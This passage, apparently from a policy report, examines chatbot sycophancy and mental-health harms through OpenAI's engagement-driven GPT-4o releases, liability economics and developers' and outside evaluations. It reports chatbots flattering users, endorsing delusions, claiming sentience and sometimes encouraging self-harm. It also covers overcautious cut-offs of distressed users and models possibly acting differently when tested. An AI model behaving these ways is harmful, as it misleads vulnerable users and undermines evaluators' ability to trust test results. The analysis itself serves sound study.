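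Evidence from real conversations is less reassuring. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who leave feedback are not typical, and they may have liked those conversations for other reasons. Even so, a developer that trained its model on this feedback would reward some of the model's riskiest replies.

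### What OpenAI's figures favoured

Something like this happened at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously. By April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI tested several versions of that month's ill-fated GPT-4o update on samples of users, and one known internally as HH did best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and went too far to keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway.

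This account is good evidence that managers gave more weight to the usage figures than to the team's warning. It is weaker evidence that flattery caused the extra use, because the candidates differed in several ways, but OpenAI's own conclusion that it had given users' approval too much weight in training supports that explanation. The account does not show that anyone expected HH to harm people.

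Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. A developer can therefore keep a flattering model even when it doesn't want the flattery, if removing it quickly would mean giving up something else.

A press report quoted in ziyunli's online notes, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes OpenAI relying on users' tastes in the same way over a longer period. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Engineers kept using this method because the model was popular, despite warnings from some staff.

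OpenAI says that it wants "healthy engagement", and that people returning to ChatGPT is a sign that it is useful. That is often true, but heavy use can also be a bad sign. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more, but either way, a developer can't tell from a rising return rate whether its users are well.

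### The fight over GPT-4o

Users' attachment to GPT-4o became public in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on a Thursday without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. On Sunday Altman said the model would return. He also said it was a mistake to so suddenly withdraw a model people depended on.

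*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% expressed dependence on it for work, with some expressing both. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business. Many were angry mainly because OpenAI had given them no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how many other users agreed.

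*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI restored GPT-4o but, from September, could move a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. The protest continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts up to March 2026.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This time OpenAI did not give way, although Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

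Even 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would be 800,000 people. If OpenAI's count included free users, who did not get GPT-4o back, the share also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it.

The episode supports the second premise only in part. Protests by a minority of customers led OpenAI to keep GPT-4o on sale for six more months, although it had already replaced it with a less sycophantic model. But people also missed GPT-4o's creativity and the habits they had built around it, not just its flattery. The commercial cost of removing the model also fell once most users had moved on, though OpenAI made a concession by making the successors warmer.

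### The price of being cautious alone

The third premise concerns competition. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusions, and some users found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Turley wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to the four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

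The October message is stronger evidence than the April release because OpenAI knew by then that agreeable behaviour could hurt people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone proposed making ChatGPT more sycophantic to reach the goal. OpenAI did let customers choose a friendlier personality, and Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

In December, a month after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red", asking staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation and to delay other products, the AP reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber losses remained a problem. These reports establish that competition was fierce, but none shows that customers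 left because a model had become safer. The premise therefore rests more on managers' fears than on measured losses.

Competition can also favour caution. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground with programmers and businesses, and Fortune (2025) had already described business customers as one group OpenAI had to compete for. Companies that use a chatbot to check their code want to know about mistakes, so they have reason to pay for a candid one. But Bloomberg does not say why these customers chose Anthropic, and a bank buying a coding assistant has little reason to ask how the same model treats lonely users. A developer can also give its consumer app a different tone from its business products.

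Reputational pressure works best against public failures, such as HH's flattery. By contrast, The New York Times had to investigate to find nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

Developers also improve their models before any law requires it. GPT-5 came out three months before the first state law on companion chatbots took effect. Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, whereas OpenAI was still working on one in April 2025. These examples show that developers do act without being forced to, but unevenly.

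Voluntary limits are easy to reverse, too. In 2021, after employees worried about users falling in love with companions on the Replika app, OpenAI barred outside developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotic conversations to adults. There may be good reasons to treat adults differently now, but customers who relied on the old limit had no way to enforce it.

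### What it would take to change the choice

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that agrees too readily with users. Retraining it would prevent 200 serious injuries a year but reduce annual profit by $60 million, mostly because some users would leave. If each injury costs the victim and the family $1 million, keeping the agreeable version causes $200 million in harm a year to preserve $60 million in profit. Without legal or reputational consequences, a developer that considered only profit would keep it.

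Now let the injured people sue. If q is the probability that an injury leads to a payment and D is the size of the payment, the developer expects to pay 200 × q × D a year. Retraining becomes the cheaper choice when

200 × q × D > $60 million, or q × D > $300,000

If each payment is $10 million, the developer's choice changes once more than 3% of injuries lead to a payment. If only 1% did, each payment would have to exceed $30 million. If courts awarded no more than the victim's loss of $1 million, more than 30% of injuries would have to lead to a payment, which is a high share when a family must first find the conversation and then prove that it caused the harm.

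Small fixed penalties would put little pressure on a developer. If all 200 victims collected the $1,000 minimum under California's SB 243 for one violation each, the developer would pay $200,000. But at the $25,000 maximum under New York's October law, penalties would reach $60 million after 2,400 violations. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly if each flattering reply to a minor counted as a separate violation.

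The cost of retraining also depends on competitors. Suppose $45 million of the $60 million cost would come from users switching to an equally agreeable chatbot. If the law binds the competitor too, those users have no reason to switch, and retraining costs only $15 million. At $10 million per payment, retraining becomes the less expensive choice once 0.75% of injuries lead to payment, instead of 3%. A rule that covers the whole market can therefore work with much weaker penalties than one that covers a single company.

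The risk to a developer's reputation could have the same effect without a law. If keeping the agreeable version carried a 50% chance each year of a scandal costing $120 million, the expected annual loss would also be $60 million. But a scandal can only happen if somebody finds out about the problem.

Liability also assumes that the developer knows how many injuries it causes, which is the weak point of the example. In early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. If a court can use a company's own measurements against it, liability may even give the company a reason not to measure, unless the law requires it to.

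All twelve companion laws require notices telling users that they are talking to an AI. These notices are unlikely to make sycophancy less harmful or less profitable. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed that a person had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much.

### The case for less liability

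Jess Miers and Ray Yeh dispute the last premise in Transformer, arguing that liability would make chatbots worse for the people it is meant to protect. They begin with the benefits of chatbots. More than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. In a study of over 1,000 Replika users, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful.

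Many of these people would not otherwise get help. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment. Some fear stigma, and a pilot may fear losing the right to fly. Others worry that a crisis line will send the police. A chatbot is available at any hour, and people may tell it things they would be ashamed to tell a doctor.

Miers and Yeh then argue that if courts can blame a developer for any conversation that came before a suicide, its safest course is to avoid such conversations, since no developer can prevent every suicide. Its chatbot would give out a crisis number at the first mention of sadness, or end the chat. These responses deepen shame and hopelessness for some people and teach them to say less next time. Established suicide prevention methods build trust before referring anyone to help.

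Miers and Yeh also expect liability to discourage research. Language models are getting better at recognising distress that older methods miss, but a company that works on the problem can be blamed when its work fails. Under pressure from regulators, large social media platforms already restricted discussion of suicide, and the people who needed it moved to places with less oversight. Miers and Yeh would rather have governments pay for better tools, as a Pennsylvania lawmaker has proposed for veterans. They also want legislators to consider a shield like Section 230, the American law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post.

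One very persuasive part of this case is that developers can be held liable for harmful conversations but mostly not for refusing to help. A family can sue over a conversation that went wrong, but someone whom a chatbot turned away will rarely know what help they missed and will hardly ever sue.

The evidence of benefit is weaker than it looks because it consists largely of users' own opinions. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise. A teenager who found a chatbot helpful may only have heard what he wanted to hear. The argument also fits suicide better than delusions, because a chatbot can continue a conversation without telling a man that he can fly.

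Miers and Yeh also overstate the reach of existing law. A suicide that follows a conversation with a chatbot does not in itself violate SB 243, so a company that kept a proper crisis protocol would have a defence under that statute, though it could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

The invented developer can show when their fear would come true. Give it a third option, a filter that ends every conversation about distress. The filter costs $20 million a year and prevents only half of the 200 injuries, because some people get worse after the chatbot cuts them off, and their families can still sue. Each payment is again $10 million. The developer's total yearly cost would be:

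| Share of injuries that lead to a payment | Keep the agreeable version | Cut off conversations | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 3% | $60 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $70 million | $60 million |

At 1% the developer changes nothing. Between 2% and 4% it installs the filter, as Miers and Yeh predict, and people who would have benefited from talking lose the chance. Above 4% it retrains the model. Moderate liability can therefore produce worse behaviour than strong liability. This result depends on courts holding the developer responsible for people it cut off. If courts never did, the filter would always be cheaper than retraining, and raising the penalty would not help.

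A complete shield from liability would remove the reason to install the filter, but also the reason to retrain. Keeping the agreeable version would cost nothing, while the filter would cost $20 million and retraining $60 million. Miers and Yeh hope that a protected company would invest in better support. It might do so for the sake of its reputation or conscience, but the shield itself would give it no incentive to.

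A conditional safe harbour could preserve that reason. Suppose another 100 injuries a year happen whatever the developer does. At 3% they add $30 million to every option, so keeping the agreeable version costs $90 million, the filter $80 million and retraining $90 million. If the law waives liability for developers that retrain and pass an outside test, retraining falls to $60 million and becomes the cheapest choice. The waiver would address Miers and Yeh's fair complaint that companies would pay for tragedies they could not prevent.

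The outside test would have to count both kinds of mistake. A developer should fail if its chatbot encourages a delusion, and also if it abandons someone who mentions feeling low, much as the FDA has proposed to treat excessive refusals as a failure in medical devices. Counting only dangerous replies would reward the filter. The test would also have to be one that some developers could fail, because otherwise it would in effect give all of them the complete shield.

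## What developers' own measurements show

A safe harbour would need a test, and developers already run some. OpenAI publishes results with most of its new models, so its record is the easiest to follow. The results come from two kinds of measurement. An offline evaluation runs a model through prepared conversations, usually hard ones. A production measurement estimates how a model behaves in real conversations. The two have produced conflicting results several times.

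### What the tests missed in April 2025

Before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI checked it in four ways. It ran offline evaluations of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it felt, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations looked mainly for ways the model might help malicious users, but also covered questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

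None of these checks measured sycophancy. A search for malicious use would not find it, because a user whose chatbot praises his impulsive plan is not malicious. The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and they did. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody on the staff explicitly flagged it, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company trusted the favourable numbers over its testers' sense that something was off.

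In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of a reply moments after reading it, so it can miss a delusion that may take weeks to develop. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a release even when the A/B test results looked good.

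In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave undesired responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. An undesired response is one that falls short of the developer's written policy. The company did not give the starting rate or the method. It also conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so good results on short exchanges are weak evidence of how ChatGPT will respond to someone who talks to it all day.

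### One update, three measurements

OpenAI documented its update of 3 October 2025 much more fully. Its main claim, based on production measurements, was that undesired responses had fallen by 65 to 80%. It also published automated test scores and clinicians' judgements.

| Type of conversation | Replies that passed the automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fall in failures on that test | Estimated fall in undesired responses in real use, same versions | Fall in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
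|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

Counting failures shows the improvement more clearly than counting successes. When the score on the self-harm test rose from 77% to 91%, failures fell from 23 to 9 in every 100 replies. A gain of the same size removes a larger share of failures near the top of the scale, where a rise from 98% to 99% halves them.

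The jump from 27% to 92% on mental health is a poor measure of how much the model improved, because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Such a test makes an old model look worse than it usually is. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer tests them only on conversations where the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's estimate for real use also improved, by 65%, so the October gain was probably not just an effect of how it chose the test.

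The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated test did, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the test compared two versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart. The older starting point should, if anything, have made the clinicians' figures higher. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 already produced over 25% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in emergencies. A further 65% fall would leave about 26% of the original number (0.75 × 0.35), a total fall of roughly 74%. The clinicians found a 39% fall in hard conversations about mental health. The figures don't contradict each other, because the clinicians judged different conversations from those in the production estimate. The range of 39 to 52% is the more relevant measure of how much better professionals find the replies in difficult cases.

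The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and how good that is depends on how often two of them would agree by luck. If each called half the replies acceptable at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If each called 80% acceptable at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

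A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If clinicians agreed on 74% of replies, kappa would be 0.48 if each accepted half the replies but 0.19 if each accepted 80%. OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair" and does not say what share of replies they accepted. A model that passes 97% of an automated test has therefore met OpenAI's policy as the grading software applies it, but may not satisfy 97% of clinicians.

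OpenAI observed the 65% fall in bad replies about suicide and self-harm in production while it was introducing both the retrained model and additional safeguards around it. The fall supports the claim that a developer can reduce bad replies quickly, but it does not show how much of the reduction came from retraining.

### How many people are involved

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added up. They also describe what users wrote rather than how ChatGPT affected them, so they include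 people who mentioned a suicide plan and received an excellent reply.

The false alarms that make rare crises hard to detect also make them hard to count. If p is the true share of users in a group, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds between 5 and 6. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, it adds about 10 false alarms, for a total of nearly 16 in 10,000, more than twice the true share. If engineers improve the detector so that it wrongly flags only one in 2,000, the total drops to between 10 and 11. Across ChatGPT's users, the detector would then flag about 400,000 fewer people, even though nothing about the users had changed.

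A developer that knows s and f can correct for such errors, but when a condition is rare, people have to check a great many conversations to estimate s and f. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, but it warned that small differences in measurement could significantly affect its numbers and that later figures might not be comparable. If it later reports that the share of users in distress has halved, the first explanation to check is a change in the detector.

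### Slips and recoveries

After OpenAI added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests, it could see when a new model did worse on them. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored lower than the October version of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), part of the safety documentation that accompanies new models. The table converts OpenAI's scores since then into failures per 100 replies.

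| Month | New model, compared with | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, with October's GPT-5 | 5.6 → 11.7 | 1.4 → 5.5 | 10.7 → 9.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, with GPT-5.1 Instant | 11.7 → 0.5 | 5.5 → 6.2 | 7.5 → 6.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.2 Instant | 0 → 1.5 | 4.8 → 0.8 | 8.0 → 8.9 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.3 Instant | 0 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 3.7 | 7.6 → 8.7 |
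| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, with June's GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.9 → 1.9 | 1.1 → 3.9 | 3.3 → 9.9 |

OpenAI changes its tests and graders, so only the two numbers in each pair are comparable. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 51% of the emotional reliance test in October's documentation and 69% in November's, a difference much larger than most of the declines in the table. GPT-5.5's reasoning version scored 0.959 on self-harm in its launch documentation and 0.917 in July 2026. OpenAI also compares against the latest version of each older model, so in some cases the older model may have changed while keeping the same name.

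OpenAI called the November results on mental health and emotional reliance a "slight regression". Failures doubled on mental health and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, though both remained far below the August version's. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would investigate. Six months earlier it had promised to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, but it evidently didn't consider this one serious enough.

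OpenAI's early production measurements suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. An A/B test is usually too small to settle such questions. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 of the old model's replies are undesired, and the test collects 50,000 replies from each model. The old model would give about 10 undesired replies and a new model that was 50% worse would give about 15, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size. With 500,000 replies from each, the expected counts would be 100 and 150, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The larger test would also expose more people to a model that might be worse.

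OpenAI's December *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that GPT-5.2 Instant recovered almost completely on mental health but did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on emotional reliance. The slower reasoning version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, improved on both. The Thinking models had been further behind because October's retraining was for ChatGPT's default model. In November, GPT-5 Thinking still failed more than half of the hard mental health conversations, and GPT-5.1 Thinking failed nearly a third.

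OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot writes and a grader scores every reply. Earlier tests used prepared conversations, often long and already containing bad replies from older models, and scored only the final reply. The new tests are closer to how a delusion might develop, but scoring every reply also changes what a score means. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of breaking the policy, only 35% of ten-reply conversations would be free of violations (0.9¹⁰). In practice, violations probably cluster, so more conversations are clean and the rest contain more violations.

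The self-harm results show how a model can get worse over successive releases without any single release looking alarming. On the older kind of test, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports 6.4 failures per 100 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 11.6 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 12.2 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its immediate predecessor and correctly found no statistically significant difference, but the failure rate had nearly doubled since GPT-5.2 Instant.

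An update to GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026 then cut failures in simulated self-harm conversations from 14.8 to 3.3 per 100. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in August its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 9.9 times per 100, a statistically significant worsening that undid more than half of that improvement. The reasoning models' failure rates in simulated mental health conversations had varied even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reports 1.5 failures per 100 for GPT-5.4, 18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.9 for that month's version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixing a problem in one model therefore doesn't guarantee that the next will avoid it, so developers have to test for the same harm every time.

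OpenAI did not see more undesired responses about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant or August's GPT-5.6 Sol on real users. This is reassuring, but it has several possible explanations. OpenAI runs its offline evaluations without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public, so those safeguards may have caught the extra failures. The trials may also have been too small to reveal them, or the hard conversations used in the evaluations may be too unlike ordinary ones to predict what happens there. In March, May and August, OpenAI promised in almost the same words to investigate why its tests and trials gave different results, but none of the three documents explains the difference.

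In July, OpenAI described a method that might narrow the gap. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one and had software grade it. From this it predicted that forbidden replies about mental health would fall from roughly 30 to 20 in every 100,000 turns across all ChatGPT conversations. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last replies and compared the results with the originals. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

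These are among the few absolute rates that OpenAI has published, and they don't fit easily with its older estimates. In October 2025 it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. It would be surprising if bad replies about mental health were more common than messages from people with such signs. The newer category may be broader, or the software may wrongly flag many replies, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The method also replaces only one reply. If a chatbot has spent a week persuading a user that he lives in a simulation, a better final message doesn't show whether the new model would have avoided persuading him.

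### Danger that emerges slowly

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In May 2026 it reported on harder cases, in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI said that after new training, safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively.

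OpenAI gave no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean that safe responses rose from 20% of cases to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The old rate can't have been above 67%, because a 50% improvement would then push the new rate past 100%. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, the old rate can't have been above 50%.) At least a third of the replies in these tests must therefore have been unsafe before the update, several months after OpenAI had reported 95% reliability on a different set of long conversations. Both figures can be accurate, because the score depends so much on which conversations the developer chooses.

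OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests in which typically no single message reveals that the user may be planning self-harm or violence. OpenAI ran them with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from earlier conversations, and found significant gains with it on every test. It also found that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. Together, these results are better evidence than a safety score alone, because a chatbot can raise its score by refusing more requests. But the comparison with Sol is a fairly weak test for self-harm, where Sol had done worse than the model it replaced.

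Astra's documentation also covers users under 18. OpenAI first published separate results for this group in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 19% of hard conversations about eating disorders but only 1.3% of those about self-harm. An average across all six categories would have hidden how poorly the model did on eating disorders, its weakest category. Astra improved in every category, and its gain on eating disorders was among the largest.

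### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's figures from December 2025 are a good illustration of how much the type of test matters. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the older Opus 4.1 on suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older Claude model | 36% | 91% |

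Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score almost equally well on single messages, but the other tests show that Opus 4.1 did badly once a conversation had developed. Had Anthropic published only the first row, readers would have missed that problem and most of the improvement. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects, so it did not achieve its scores by avoiding those subjects.

The results on sycophancy are harder to interpret. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when Opus 4.5 took over real conversations from older models, it changed course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5. Many of these conversations may have had nothing to correct, because Anthropic had not specifically selected ones in which the older model had been sycophantic. Even so,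 Anthropic concluded that all its models had significant room for improvement.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in ordinary use. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations and used software to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users objected to something Claude had written and 9% when they did not.

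Sycophancy is much easier to count than psychosis because it is so common. By Anthropic's percentages, the sample contained roughly 4,500 conversations about relationships, of which about 1,100 were sycophantic. Only a very poor detector would produce enough false alarms to account for most of them. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 about relationships, but this was in a stress test using conversations in which older models had already flattered the user. The result doesn't show that the rate in ordinary use fell from 25% to about 12%. Anthropic also cautions that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

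Google has published much less. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write that the company has trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to distinguish gently between what a user experiences and what is objectively true. They describe a new button that connects users in crisis to a helpline, but give no figures on how often Gemini responds well. In a statement about a lawsuit, Google said that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations and that Gemini had referred the user to a crisis hotline many times. Without a rate, outsiders cannot tell how Gemini compares with ChatGPT or whether it has improved. The referrals are also limited evidence that Gemini responded well, since ChatGPT offered Alexander Taylor crisis resources too, after assuring him that Juliet could hear him.

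### Who marks the test

In all these cases the developer writes the policy, chooses the test conversations and builds or selects the grader. Willison's blog post *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* complained that the OpenAI document of the same name gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond category names. Outsiders can't judge whether the test conversations resemble Eugene Torres's without seeing them. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, adds that OpenAI's mental health and self-harm tests measure only whether the model broke the policy. A stiff, scripted reply can pass such a test even if it makes a frightened person feel worse.

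The graders are mostly language models. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find sycophancy in conversations with Claude, and people checked only a small share of its verdicts. If a grader and the model it grades both fail to recognise a problem, the test will miss it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions, and the same limitation could apply to tests that simulate a user in distress.

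The developers have also published unflattering results. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol had regressed, and Anthropic published the 10% figure for its best model at the time. This makes it more believable that the large improvements are real, at least by the companies' own standards. But the companies disclosed these results voluntarily and can stop doing so.

None of the figures records what happened to users afterwards. A grader could have marked down ChatGPT's advice that Torres give up his medication, but the score would not have shown whether he followed it. The closest is a June 2025 study in which Anthropic found that people who came to Claude for counselling, coaching or company typically wrote more positively as the conversation went on. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. But people also sound happier when someone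 flatters them, and a person entering a manic episode may sound even happier.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the conversations about personal guidance, users mentioned having sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. To learn what the other users did next, Anthropic suggests interviewing people after Claude has advised them.

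## What independent tests and user reports show

Outside researchers study transcripts that users share and conversations that the researchers stage themselves. Most of their results agree with the developers' figures in showing that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic reinforce delusions less often than GPT-4o did. But the size of the improvement depends on how long the conversation is and how the tester accesses the model, and newer models have done worse in some tests involving dangerous information.

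### Transcripts from harmed users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analysed the logs of 19 chatbot users who had suffered psychological harm, according to them or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers had a language model label each message for 28 behaviours, and checked a sample of 560 themselves. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and chatbots presenting themselves as sentient in 21.2% of chatbot messages.

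Two researchers read every message the software had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For the 82 confirmed messages about violence, the paper gives conflicting figures on how often chatbots encouraged the user, 17% in one place and a third in another. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The chatbots' affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may simply have talked more. The researchers studied only logs with signs of delusions, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

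The same group turned logs from 18 users into a test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long. For each user message, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. The researchers score that reply and discard it, so the next prompt contains the original chatbot's reply instead. Anthropic uses the same prefilling technique, which makes the tested model respond to a conversation that another model has already led astray.

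A judge, GPT-5.1, rates from 0 to 10 how clearly each reply shows one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. Each behaviour has a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, and the score for a model is

rate = replies at or above the cutoff / all replies scored for that behaviour

A reply counts as endorsing a delusion if it is rated 7 or higher. Lower ratings don't count at all, so a model could improve its score a great deal by giving slightly vaguer replies.

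| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 48.9% | 20.6% |
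| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

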